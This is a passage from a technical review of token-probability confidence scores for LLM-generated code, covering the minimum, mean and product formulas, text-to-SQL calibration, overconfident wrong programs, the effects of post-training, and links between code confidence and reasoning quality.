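
By distance, the minimum appears to be about ten times better than the means. Much of this is an effect of scale. If we multiply every value of a score by a constant $a$, the ranking stays the same for any positive $a$, but the distance becomes

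$$W(a s^+, a s^-) = a\,W(s^+, s^-)$$

A program's minimum token probability can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, while the mean is close to 1 for most programs, so the minimum can produce a larger distance between correct and incorrect code.

A made-up example shows that a score can have a larger distance and still rank revisions worse. Suppose one score gives every correct revision 0.99 and every incorrect one 0.97. The distance is 0.02, but the AUROC is 1. Another score gives 0.8 to 60% of the correct revisions and 40% of the incorrect ones, and 0.2 to the rest. Its distance is 0.12, six times as large, but its AUROC is 0.60. A wide spread helps with fitting a calibration curve, which was Lin and colleagues' main purpose, but it isn't evidence of better ranking.

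The rank correlation doesn't have this problem. For a score without ties and a share $r$ of correct revisions, it is related to AUROC by

$$\tau_b \approx (2\,\text{AUROC} - 1)\sqrt{2r(1-r)}$$

The first factor is the share of correct–incorrect pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The square root accounts for pairs with the same label, which Kendall's formula also counts. When a third of the revisions are correct, as is typical for exact matches on the bugs, the square root is 2/3. The minimum's range of 0.26 to 0.45 then corresponds to AUROCs of roughly 0.70 to 0.84, and the means' range of 0.13 to 0.39 to roughly 0.60 to 0.79. The minimum still ranks revisions better than the means, but by far less than tenfold. The lowest-k average and the attention-weighted score fall between the minimum and the means, and they match or beat the means for 10 of the 14 models on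 both bugs and vulnerabilities.

In code review the order reverses, and the two means rank best. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the number of acceptable edits. Each bug or vulnerability comes with a specific warning, such as one about a cookie whose `Secure` setting is false, and there are few ways to fix it. A human reviewer may make a more open request, such as for a unified way to handle a feature. A token in a correct edit can then have a low probability because the model divides probability among several good edits.

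This explanation is plausible but fits the labels poorly. Under exact match, a model that splits its probability between two good edits is less likely to be marked correct, so its low probability should still help predict the label. The number of choices may matter more, because an open-ended edit involves many and must match the reference on all of them. A score that uses every token has an advantage on such edits because it reflects the uncertainty about each choice.

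None of the six rows involves running the code. The closest is "checks passed", meaning that a program analyser no longer reports the vulnerability and finds no new problem. The rank correlations in that row never exceed 0.18, and for at least one model the minimum was useless. The study therefore gives good evidence about which revisions resemble the programmer's own, but its evidence about whether they work is weak.

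### Short programs and database queries

Earlier work on very short programs also favoured the minimum. In semantic parsing, a model turns a request in ordinary language into a small program, such as a calendar command. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme (2022), in *Calibrated Interpretation*, took the maximum softmax probability at each position and compared the minimum with the average over the whole program. Their concern was dilution by confident tokens, such as the `SELECT` that begins most SQL queries. On a set of calendar and assistant requests, they measured these calibration errors, in percentage points:

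| Model | Minimum | Average |
|---|---|---|
| BART-large | 6.23 | 16.85 |
| T5-large | 8.29 | 18.01 |
| MISO | 5.57 | 5.49 |

The comparison covers only calibration, which favours the lower of two scores when a model is overconfident. For MISO, the average is as well calibrated as the minimum. BART and T5 write the program as text, with all its brackets, while MISO builds the program's structure directly and, as *Did You Mean...?* (2023) explains, predicts only content such as functions and arguments. The models differ in other ways too, but we would expect this result if easy tokens such as brackets harm the average by diluting it. *Did You Mean...?* uses the minimum.

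For SQL, the product of the token probabilities is a stronger alternative to the minimum. *Text-to-SQL Calibration* (Ramachandran and Sarawagi, 2024) compared four formulas on two benchmarks: Spider, with 1,034 mostly short queries, and BIRD, with 1,534 longer and harder ones. A query counted as correct if it returned the same result as the reference query. The AUROC ranges cover the four models that supplied the probabilities.

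| Score | Spider | BIRD |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.746–0.797 | 0.730–0.757 |
| Minimum | 0.636–0.689 | 0.651–0.670 |
| Average | 0.541–0.620 | 0.618–0.717 |
| Geometric mean | 0.539–0.620 | 0.631–0.697 |

The product won all eight comparisons. The minimum came second on Spider for every model but last on BIRD for three of the four.

These results call for caution because the probabilities came from open models that read finished queries, not necessarily from the models that wrote them. Query length alone could also explain some of the product's success, and the paper has no length-only baseline to rule this out.

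A later study found a different result for the longer queries. In *Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models*, Entezari Maleki, Pourreza and Rafiei (2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model, using the probabilities each model assigned to the tokens in its own queries. On Spider, the product beat the average for all four models, with AUROCs of 0.630 to 0.772 against 0.584 to 0.684. On BIRD, the average did better for all four, with 0.740 to 0.766 against 0.678 to 0.724. They did not test the minimum. Their longest group included every query of more than 26 tokens. Many Python programs are ten times that length, so the product is a poor choice for them.

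Entezari Maleki and colleagues improved on all of these scores by taking SQL's rules into account. Their method ignores tokens that don't affect the result, such as extra spaces and optional keywords, and adds up the probabilities of equivalent tokens. For example, if a model gives 0.55 to `!=` and 0.43 to `<>`, which both mean "not equal", an ordinary score for `!=` uses only the 0.55. The combined probability is 0.98, which leaves little for tokens with other meanings. The method also combines probabilities across upper and lower case and, where it is safe, across different column orders.

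With this correction, the average reached AUROCs of 0.779 to 0.831 on BIRD, and the product reached 0.653 to 0.799 on Spider. For GPT-3.5 on BIRD, putting the uninformative tokens back lowered the AUROC by 5.7%, and treating upper and lower case as different lowered it by 3.8%. Merging synonyms such as `!=` and `<>` contributed only 0.5%, so most of the benefit comes from the simpler steps of removing uninformative tokens and ignoring case.

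They also tried counting only the names of tables and columns and the values in conditions, much as Cheng and colleagues count only names and literals. For all four models, this improved the average on BIRD and worsened the product on Spider. So dropping keywords and operators sometimes helps, but it can discard useful information.

### Why the studies disagree

The number of decisions in the output explains a good part of the disagreement. A short SQL query may have 20 tokens, most of which matter, so it makes sense to multiply all their probabilities. In long programs, length affects the product and the means more, so scores based on the least certain tokens have an advantage. These scores work best when the task has a few critical choices with one right answer each, as in fixing a specific bug.

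When code can validly continue in more than one way, the model divides its probability among the options. This makes every formula less reliable, especially the minimum, whose whole score can depend on a choice between two good variable names. That may be why using five positions did better than using one on the open models. Entezari Maleki and colleagues address the problem directly by merging equivalent tokens, but this is much harder in Python, where two correct programs can differ in far more than spelling.

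Differences in AUROC between languages may come more from the problem sets than from the languages themselves. *Functional Entropy* suggests that Java's AUROCs are lower than Python's because Java programs contain more rigid boilerplate, but its Java problems were translated from MBPP, while its Python problems came from programming contests. On the original MBPP in Python, top-5 entropy had AUROCs of only 0.57 to 0.62 in *Code Is More Than Text*, lower than the 0.63 to 0.67 of minimum negentropy on the Java translation. This comparison is uncertain because the models and scores also differ. Contest problems vary more in difficulty than MBPP's exercises, which may have raised the Python AUROCs in *Functional Entropy*.

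Results vary a lot even within one language and one benchmark. Ramachandran and Sarawagi report that the product of Llama 70B's token probabilities on Spider has an AUROC ranging from 0.555 on a database about course teachers to 0.927 on one about poker players. Some of these databases have few questions, so part of the spread is noise.

The model's effect is the hardest to explain. No obvious property, including size and coding skill, explains why the geometric mean does well on GPT-4o-mini but nearly fails on Gemini 2.5 Pro, or the gap between Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Asking a model to check its own SQL also works better with some models than others. In Ramachandran and Sarawagi's tests on Spider, this had an AUROC of 0.804 with Llama 70B, slightly better than the product, and 0.489 with Llama 8B, no better than guessing.

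### A reasonable default

For functions and whole programs, the evidence supports starting with entropy at the least certain positions. With an open-weight model, that means top-5 entropy over the full vocabulary. With a hosted model that returns a few alternatives per token, minimum negentropy is the best-tested choice. *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025) also uses the single highest entropy when the full distribution is available, and uses the average logprob for a ChatGPT-based system where it isn't. The results in *Functional Entropy* suggest that the minimum token probability would usually be a better fallback, at least for longer programs.

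The geometric mean is also worth computing, since it needs only the same saved logprobs. A user with a few hundred tested programs can then see whether their model behaves like Gemini 2.5 Pro or like GPT-4o. For edits with many acceptable versions, the geometric mean is the better starting point. For short SQL queries, the product is better, and for longer ones the average is, preferably after removing tokens that don't affect the result. The survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) also recommends such syntax-aware scores when running queries would take too long. When the stakes are high, it recommends running several queries and comparing their results.

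Nearly all the comparisons used one program per task, so these defaults may not hold when choosing between several programs for the same task. Even the best combination leaves many errors undetected. Single-program scores mostly had AUROCs between 0.6 and 0.8, so an incorrect program outscores a correct one in 20 to 40% of pairs. A better formula can't help when every token in a wrong program has a high probability, the kind of failure Rathnasuriya and Yang studied.

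## Why wrong programs can receive high confidence

Rathnasuriya and Yang call a program an "overconfident failure" if it fails its tests but gets a confidence score as high as those of working programs. In their October 2026 study, four open models wrote code for HumanEval+, MBPP+ and BigCodeBench. The models were the instruction-tuned versions of CodeLlama-7B, DeepSeek-Coder-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and OpenCoder-8B. They date from 2023 and 2024 and are small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Token scores often did better on the larger commercial models in *Functional Entropy*, so they may also do better on current models than they did in this study.

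### How little the scores differ

The study first tried 17 signals that are available once the program has been generated. Some use the token probabilities of one program, some measure how much up to ten sampled programs differ, and two come from a language model that judges the code. The best signal for each model on each benchmark, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, had an AUROC between 0.598 and 0.696. No model had the same best signal on both benchmarks. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because picking the best of 17 signals after seeing the results favours signals that scored well by chance.

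Six other signals used only the prompt. For CodeLlama on HumanEval+, one of them, the entropy of the first token, had an AUROC of 0.700, higher than any of the 17 signals from the finished program. The model had not yet written any code, so this signal can only reflect the task. Confidence scores therefore probably partly reflect how difficult the task is.

The table shows the average token probability and the average over the 10% of tokens with the lowest probability. Each cell gives the mean for correct programs, then the mean for incorrect ones.

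| Benchmark | Model | Pass rate | Average | Lowest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | CodeLlama | 34.1% | 0.962 / 0.956 | 0.703 / 0.651 |
| HumanEval+ | DeepSeek-Coder | 70.1% | 0.951 / 0.943 | 0.642 / 0.607 |
| HumanEval+ | OpenCoder | 78.0% | 0.956 / 0.948 | 0.675 / 0.631 |
| HumanEval+ | Qwen2.5-Coder | 71.3% | 0.947 / 0.935 | 0.619 / 0.559 |
| MBPP+ | CodeLlama | 46.0% | 0.925 / 0.919 | 0.542 / 0.525 |
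| MBPP+ | DeepSeek-Coder | 66.1% | 0.944 / 0.938 | 0.609 / 0.589 |
| MBPP+ | OpenCoder | 71.2% | 0.924 / 0.922 | 0.550 / 0.542 |
| MBPP+ | Qwen2.5-Coder | 65.9% | 0.901 / 0.881 | 0.480 / 0.439 |
| BigCodeBench | CodeLlama | 6.5% | 0.943 / 0.956 | 0.602 / 0.730 |
| BigCodeBench | DeepSeek-Coder | 20.6% | 0.913 / 0.909 | 0.511 / 0.498 |
| BigCodeBench | OpenCoder | 23.8% | 0.936 / 0.934 | 0.580 / 0.577 |
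| BigCodeBench | Qwen2.5-Coder | 8.2% | 0.897 / 0.920 | 0.455 / 0.574 |

On HumanEval+, the averages for correct and incorrect programs differ by only about 0.01. That sounds like nothing, but the scores within each group don't vary much either. If both groups follow a bell curve with means $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ and standard deviations $\sigma_+$ and $\sigma_-$, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\sqrt{\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2}}\right)$$

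where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For CodeLlama on HumanEval+ the standard deviations are 0.012 and 0.014, so a difference of 0.006 gives an AUROC of about 0.63. Across the four models, the same estimate gives 0.60 to 0.63 for the average and 0.62 to 0.68 for the lowest 10%. On MBPP+ the lowest 10% has no such advantage, with 0.53 to 0.61 against 0.52 to 0.63. The signal is real but weak, and looking only at the least certain tokens doesn't always help.

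Accepting only the highest-confidence programs gave mixed results for the same reason. On MBPP+, Qwen2.5-Coder's accuracy rose from 65.9% for all programs to 80.0% for the top quarter by average token probability, while OpenCoder's fell from 71.2% to 67.4%. On BigCodeBench, none of the top 10% of programs from CodeLlama or Qwen2.5-Coder passed, whether ranked by probability or entropy.

Even after rescaling, the Brier skill score was close to zero in nearly every case. The best result in the study was 0.041, for Qwen2.5-Coder's lowest-10% average on MBPP+.

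Rathnasuriya and Yang also examined the hidden states of CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder, which are the long lists of numbers that represent each token at each layer. They calculated the effective rank of these states, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary. On HumanEval+, failing programs had a higher effective rank than passing ones in many middle and later layers. The network may therefore contain information about correctness that its output probabilities don't show. Rathnasuriya and Yang call this result exploratory. If the failing programs were longer, length alone could produce some of the difference, because the states of more tokens can vary in more directions.

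### Testing the reversal on BigCodeBench

Two models, CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder, assigned higher confidence to their wrong programs than to their correct ones. They also passed very few BigCodeBench tasks, so something may have gone wrong with their output.

*OpenCoder* (2024) tested all four models on the same benchmarks. The table gives the October 2026 study's pass rates first and the published ones second. The published DeepSeek-Coder figures are for a version listed at 6.7 billion parameters.

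| Model | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 34.1 / 39.6 | 46.0 / 33.6 | 6.5 / 21.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 70.1 / 70.7 | 66.1 / 66.1 | 20.6 / 35.5 |
| OpenCoder | 78.0 / 78.7 | 71.2 / 69.0 | 23.8 / 40.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 71.3 / 84.1 | 65.9 / 71.7 | 8.2 / 41.0 |

DeepSeek-Coder and OpenCoder come close to their published results on the two easier benchmarks and reach a bit under 60% of them on BigCodeBench. The two models with reversed confidence, CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder, are furthest from their published results, reaching only 30% and 20% of them on BigCodeBench.

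The choice of benchmark version doesn't explain the difference. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) describes two versions of each BigCodeBench task, a "complete" one with detailed documentation and a shorter "instruct" one that reads like a user's request. The published figures above are for the "instruct" version. Rathnasuriya and Yang don't specify which version they used, but the "complete" version should not be much harder for Qwen2.5-Coder. *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024) reports that the same model scored 45.8% on it before instruction tuning.

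A fault in extracting the code from the reply could produce low pass rates by making working programs fail. Adding these programs to the "incorrect" group should bring the two groups' confidence closer together. The fault would raise the incorrect group's confidence above the correct group's only if it mainly affected the most confident programs.

Degenerate output fits the data better. For the two reversed models, the lowest-10% averages vary about twice as much among failing programs as among passing ones, with standard deviations of 0.204 against 0.094 for CodeLlama and 0.223 against 0.122 for Qwen2.5-Coder. A separate group of failing outputs with almost no uncertain tokens would produce this wider spread. For the other two models, the averages vary about equally among failing and passing programs.

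A rough calculation shows how large that group would have to be. Suppose a share $w$ of CodeLlama's failures have a lowest-10% average of 1, and the rest look like its correct programs, which average 0.602. Then

$$0.602\,(1-w) + w = 0.730$$

so $w$ is about 0.32. The mixture would have a standard deviation of 0.20 and a median of 0.66, and the actual values are 0.204 and 0.668. For Qwen2.5-Coder, a 27% share at about 0.90 reproduces the mean and the standard deviation, and it predicts a median of 0.51 when the actual one is 0.516. The same mixtures fit the overall averages less closely, and other mixtures might also work. But 32% of CodeLlama's 1,065 failures is about 340 programs, enough to fill the whole top quarter of its ranking, which has 285. And in fact none of the programs in that quarter passed.

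Repetition could produce wrong programs with high confidence. In *Rethinking Repetition Problems of LLMs in Code Generation*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025) show a program by CodeLlama that adds one `elif` branch after another. The conditions differ, but the probability of `elif` and the average probability of each branch both tend to rise as the branches accumulate. They also had CodeLlama continue 512 programs chosen because models had got stuck in such repetition. Under greedy decoding, it always ran to the limit of 1,024 tokens.

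Repetition also raises token probabilities outside code. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that the probability of a repeated word rises almost steadily with the number of repetitions. In one example from *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), the probabilities of a repeated sentence quickly levelled off near 1. A program that repeats the same code over and over is almost certain to fail, but it can still have a very high confidence score, even if the score uses only the least probable 10% of tokens, because the repeated code makes up most of the text.

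The study doesn't report how many outputs looped or reached a length limit, though it lists truncation among the details that could affect its measurements. Reading a few dozen of the most confident failures would probably show whether such outputs caused the reversal. Until someone does that, the reversal is poor evidence that these models are most confident when they misunderstand a task. Some of it may be genuine, since milder reversals occur elsewhere, such as the AUROC of 0.450 for mean entropy on Qwen3-32B. The small differences on HumanEval+ and MBPP+ don't depend on what caused the reversal.

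### How a wrong program gets high probabilities

Most wrong programs that receive high confidence look ordinary, and they can arise in several ways. The code examples below are made up, but the first follows a case from the October 2026 study.

A model can write a fluent solution to the wrong problem. One MBPP task asks whether a number is the difference of two squares. OpenCoder checked whether it was the sum of two squares, roughly like this:

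```python
def is_difference_of_squares(n):
    for a in range(int(n ** 0.5) + 1):
        b = int((n - a * a) ** 0.5)
        if a * a + b * b == n:
            return True
    return False
```

This program returns `False` for 3, even though 3 is a difference of two squares (4 − 1). It checks for a sum of two squares, which is a common exercise, and each line follows naturally from the one before. Any uncertainty was about what the task meant, and that need not affect the probability of any token in the program. The prompt had told the model to answer only if it was more than 95% confident and otherwise to write "I don't know", without penalty.

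A model can repeat such misunderstandings across samples. When Rathnasuriya and Yang sampled 50 programs for each of the 378 MBPP+ tasks, CodeLlama produced no working program for about 90 of them, and the other models produced none for roughly 45 to 57. The models solved most tasks either reliably or almost never. If a model makes the same mistake in nearly every sample, it must assign that mistake high probability.

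A wrong choice can also make the tokens after it predictable. Suppose the task is to return the second-largest distinct value in a list:

```python
values = sorted(numbers)
return values[-2]
```

This program returns 5 for `[5, 5, 3]`, where the answer should be 3. The correct first line is `values = sorted(set(numbers))`. Suppose that after `sorted(`, the model gives `numbers` a probability of 0.6 and `set` 0.4. The later tokens are easy to predict in either program, because each probability is conditioned on the text so far, including any mistake. If both programs have 30 tokens and all the others have a probability of 0.99, the geometric mean is 0.974 for the wrong program and 0.961 for the correct one. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so an error like this can't be found by looking for tokens the model ranked second.

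In this example, the minimum token probability of 0.6 is a sign that the model was uncertain about a choice. Lin and colleagues designed their attention-weighted score for cases like this, where one uncertain choice can cause a series of later errors. But if the model gives `numbers` a probability of 0.98, that sign is missing.

Boilerplate hides mistakes in another way. This function adds up the prices in a spreadsheet file:

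```python
import csv

def total_price(path):
    with open(path, newline="") as f:
        reader = csv.DictReader(f)
        return sum(int(row["price"]) for row in reader)
```

A program that reads prices from a file and converts them with `int` crashes on "4.50", because `int` accepts only text that represents a whole number. Using `float` instead fixes it. Nearly all the other code is standard for reading such a file, so its tokens tend to have high probabilities, and a mean over all the tokens can hide a low probability for `int`. Scores based on the least certain tokens avoid this, but only if the model did give `int` a low probability.

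Memorised patterns can make even the decisive token look certain. A program might add a row to a table in pandas, a Python library for data, like this:

```python
table = table.append(row, ignore_index=True)
```

Calling `append` on a pandas DataFrame was correct for years and is therefore common in published code, but pandas 2.0 removed the method and the call now fails. A high probability for `append` may accurately reflect how often programmers wrote it. *OpenCoder* reports that training data contains a lot of outdated library code, which models reproduce, and tries to counter this with 110,000 training examples based on up-to-date documentation. We expect such errors to matter more on BigCodeBench, whose tasks draw on 139 libraries, than on MBPP+, though nobody seems to have counted them.

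A better formula can address only some of these causes. Focusing on the least probable tokens helps with boilerplate and sometimes with an early wrong choice. It doesn't help with a misread task or an outdated habit, where the model can assign every token a high probability. Finding those errors requires information beyond the token probabilities, such as a test or the current documentation.

### Why correct code can score low

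The opposite error, low confidence in a correct program, occurs when there are many good ways to write the program. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) give an example from ordinary language in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. A model asked for the capital of France might answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Each wording gets only part of the probability, even if the model always names Paris.

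Code offers more of these choices. A running sum can be called `total`, `result` or `acc`, and the program can use a loop or the built-in `sum`. Suppose a program of $T$ tokens has $k$ positions with $m$ equally likely and equally good options, and every other token is certain. Its geometric mean is then

$$G = m^{-k/T}$$

If a 40-token program has five positions with four equally likely options each, the geometric mean of its token probabilities is 0.84 and the minimum is 0.25. Both are lower than for the buggy `sorted(numbers)` program above. The probability of any one version is 1 in 1,024, but all 1,024 versions work, and together they have a probability of 1. In practice, each choice of name lowers the score only a little, because once the model has called a variable `total`, it is unlikely to call it anything else later.

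Training contributes to this. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) points out that a training example usually shows one of many correct programs, whereas the tests accept any of them. The ordinary training objective rewards the model for matching the version it is shown. If different programmers write the same function in different ways, the best strategy is to spread the probability over all of them. The paper adds a penalty on token entropy:

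$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl[-\log p(y_t) + \lambda H_t\Bigr]$$

Here $p(y_t)$ is the probability of the example's token, $H_t$ is the token entropy, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes the model to concentrate probability on fewer versions. This should raise the scores of correct programs, but the formula doesn't prevent it from raising the scores of incorrect ones too.

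In principle, we should add up the probabilities of all outputs that mean the same thing. Nakkiran and colleagues estimate this total by sampling 50 answers to each question, grouping them by meaning and taking the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. For base models, which have only learned to predict text, this confidence was well calibrated on trivia and maths questions when the model answered immediately. *Functional Entropy* applies a similar idea to code by grouping equivalent programs.

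Nakkiran and colleagues argue that ordinary training removes calibration errors that are easy to correct. If a model were 70% confident on questions it gets right 60% of the time, lowering the probability of those answers would improve its predictions, so training should already have done it. But this works only if the model can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. That is plausible for a question about the capital of France, but much less so for a 200-token program, whose behaviour may depend on a choice in the last line. They didn't test code, but they found that base models were no longer well calibrated on maths problems when the models worked through the steps before answering. So there is little reason to expect well-calibrated token probabilities to give a well-calibrated estimate of whether the whole program is correct.

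### How post-training changes the probabilities

The models people use have also gone through post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example replies. Reinforcement learning or a related method then makes replies with a high reward or a good human rating more likely.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that, on a set of multiple-choice questions, the probabilities the base version of GPT-4 gave to options A to D closely matched how often those options were correct. The match was much worse after post-training.

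Newer models show the same pattern. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of six open models on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.167 |
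| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.245 |

Every model became more accurate and less well calibrated. Calibration error rose by 0.158 on average, mostly because of the training itself. The chat template, the hidden formatting that marks who is speaking, accounted for only 0.027 of the increase.

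The same paper found that a model's probability of "True" was on average 15.8 percentage points higher when the chat presented an answer as the model's own than when the identical answer appeared in the user's message. When a model is asked whether its program is correct, presenting the program as the user's code may therefore reduce the overconfidence, although the 15.8-point figure comes from MMLU and not from code.

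It is less clear which stage of post-training worsens calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version also trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse replies. This fits their theory, since supervised fine-tuning rewards accurate next-token probabilities and DPO does not. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on the same data with different methods and found an ECE of 0.034 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.135 after reinforcement learning.

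*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) suggests why reinforcement learning doesn't fix poor calibration. Reinforcement learning can only raise or lower the probability of outputs the model already produces. The researchers sampled 64 outputs for each question, looked at the probability of the final answer token, and found no well-calibrated outputs for the training to reinforce.

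*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning can significantly worsen calibration by itself. Label smoothing, which trains the model to leave a little probability for tokens other than the one in the example, reduced calibration error for every model and dataset in the paper. The training data and its similarity to the test questions probably matter as much as the training method.

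Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also blame the benchmarks that developers optimise for. Most give zero points both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but cannot lower it.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions with short answers. For code, Rathnasuriya and Yang compared base and instruction-tuned versions of OpenCoder and DeepSeek-Coder on MBPP+. Instruction tuning raised the average token probability of OpenCoder's failing programs from 0.869 to 0.922 and lowered their entropy from 0.475 to 0.240. Its passing programs shifted by a similar amount, so the ranking hardly changed.

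DeepSeek-Coder also became more confident in its failures after post-training, but its average token probability became better at ranking correct programs above incorrect ones. The AUROC rose from 0.439 to 0.565 (95% interval for the change, 0.045 to 0.209). Post-training can therefore make the scores less accurate as probabilities while improving their ranking of programs. It can also make a threshold chosen for the base model unsuitable for the tuned one. A cut-off of 0.9 would reject the average failing program from the base version of OpenCoder but accept the average one from the tuned version.

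## What confidence in the code says about the reasoning behind it

Token probabilities directly measure only how likely the code is as text, so high values don't establish that the code is correct or that the model understood the problem and reasoned soundly. Likely code can be wrong, as the previous section showed. Correct code can also come from bad reasoning, which tests can't detect because they only run the finished program.

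### Working code from bad reasoning

Suppose a model has to write a function that checks whether a number is prime. It reasons that every non-prime number above 1 has a divisor between 1 and its square root, not counting the root itself. This is false for 9, whose only divisor besides 1 and 9 is 3. The model then writes the usual code:

```python
def is_prime(n):
    if n < 2:
        return False
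    for d in range(2, int(n ** 0.5) + 1):
        if n % d == 0:
            return False
    return True
```

The `+ 1` makes the loop include the square root, so the function is correct. If the model had followed its own reasoning, the function would have classified 9 as prime. The `+ 1` probably gets a high probability because most published versions of the function contain it. In that case, the high probability is a good predictor that the code works, but it is unrelated to the false step in the reasoning.

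A program can also pass its tests even though the reasoning behind it is wrong. *Program-Aided Reasoners (Better) Know What They Know* (Kabra, Rangreji and colleagues, 2023) quotes a school maths problem about a robe that takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white, for a total of 3 bolts. A program that misreads "half that much" as "one less" computes 2 + (2 − 1) and also gets 3. A harder version replaces the 2 with 2,287,720. The correct answer is then 3,431,580, but the faulty program returns 4,575,439.

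The reverse happens when a model plans a solution correctly and makes a slip in the code, such as converting prices with `int`.

Human ratings suggest that the quality of a model's reasoning is only loosely related to whether its code works. In *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025) had 21 people rate the reasoning that six models wrote for 100 BigCodeBench tasks. The most common problem was incompleteness (44.5%), especially missing edge cases (32.17%). But the correlation between completeness and failure was −0.219 on hard tasks and −0.096 on the others. Tests that don't cover the edge cases could explain part of this weak correlation. The raters also read numbered steps that the prompt had asked for, which may not match the computation that produced the code.

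### Models that answer questions by writing a program

In program-aided reasoning, a model answers a question by writing a program, which a computer runs to get the answer. The program contains most of the reasoning, so confidence in the code should be more informative about the reasoning here than elsewhere.

Kabra and colleagues compared this method with chain-of-thought prompting, where the model works through the steps in words. Each model answered every question ten times at temperature 1, and its confidence was the share of runs that gave the most common answer. If seven of ten programs return 12, for example, the confidence is 0.7. The study did not use token probabilities, which its OpenAI models did not provide.

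The table shows the expected calibration error, first for worded reasoning and then for programs.

| Model | School maths | Same, large numbers | Counting objects | Repeating words | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-13B | 0.06 / 0.08 | 0.12 / 0.14 | 0.08 / 0.06 | 0.11 / 0.17 | 0.06 / 0.05 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 0.19 / 0.07 | 0.07 / 0.03 | 0.17 / 0.14 | 0.18 / 0.23 | 0.09 / 0.18 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.04 / 0.03 | 0.15 / 0.07 | 0.29 / 0.02 | 0.20 / 0.06 | 0.19 / 0.11 |
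| gpt-3.5-turbo | 0.05 / 0.03 | 0.13 / 0.05 | 0.38 / 0.03 | 0.18 / 0.16 | 0.17 / 0.13 |

Programs were better calibrated in 15 of the 20 comparisons, including all ten with OpenAI models. They were usually more accurate too, which could explain the better calibration. Kabra and colleagues controlled for accuracy and found that programs still lowered the calibration error by 0.103 for the OpenAI models, but they found no significant effect for the LLaMA models.

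They noticed that the better-calibrated method usually also produced more similar solutions, and that programs tend to share a fixed structure of setting up the variables, calculating, and returning the result. However, agreement doesn't guarantee sound reasoning, because the confidence is still 1 if all ten programs make the same mistake, such as treating "half that much" as "one less".

These models are now several generations old. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) later asked a small Qwen model to state its confidence in its answers. On the MATH-500 questions that it got wrong in every set-up, its average confidence was 0.971 without tools, 0.913 when prompted to use a code interpreter and 0.890 after reinforcement learning with one. Web search instead raised confidence in wrong answers on a set of factual questions, from 0.859 to 0.967 after training.

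This fits the 2023 result only loosely. A confidence of 0.890 in wrong answers is still far too high, and prompting the model to use the interpreter cut its accuracy on MATH-500 from 63.4% to 48.6%. The lower confidence with the interpreter may therefore not mean better calibration. Stated confidence is also a different measure from token probability.

### A direct comparison with reasoning quality

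Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *When to Trust Tools?*. They studied models that solve maths problems by alternating between reasoning in words and running Python code. They measured confidence in each block of code as the geometric mean of the maximum softmax probabilities across its tokens. A process reward model, a separate model trained to judge individual steps of reasoning, then rated the reasoning before the code. The ratings rose roughly in proportion to confidence in the code.

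Confident code tended to follow reasoning that a separate reward model scored highly. Difficulty may explain much of this, because easy problems tend to produce both good reasoning and confident code. Comparing several attempts at the same problem would control for difficulty. The reward model may also give higher scores to familiar-looking text, which tends to have high token probabilities whether or not it is sound.

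Xu and colleagues also show how far code and reasoning can diverge within one response. A problem asks for the square of the smallest distance between the origin and the curve $y = \frac{1}{2}x^2 - 9$. With $u = x^2$, the squared distance is

$$u + \left(\frac{u}{2} - 9\right)^2 = \frac{u^2}{4} - 8u + 81$$

which is smallest at $u = 16$, where it equals 17. The model's code returned 17, but its worded reasoning arrived at 18, and it answered 18. Such conflicts were common. Between 40% and 60% of wrong responses contained a contradiction between the reasoning and the code's result, according to a language model that reviewed more than 32,000 cases. In over half of these conflicts, the model sided with its own reasoning.

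If the confidence score is at least 0.96, their remedy inserts an instruction to believe the code's result. Otherwise, it inserts an instruction to reconsider the code and the reasoning. This raised average accuracy by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points across eight models. Thresholds so low or so high that the model always got the same instruction gave worse results, so the score must contain some information about whether to trust the code. This comparison is evidence about the code's output, but not about the reasoning that preceded it.

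### When the reasoning comes first

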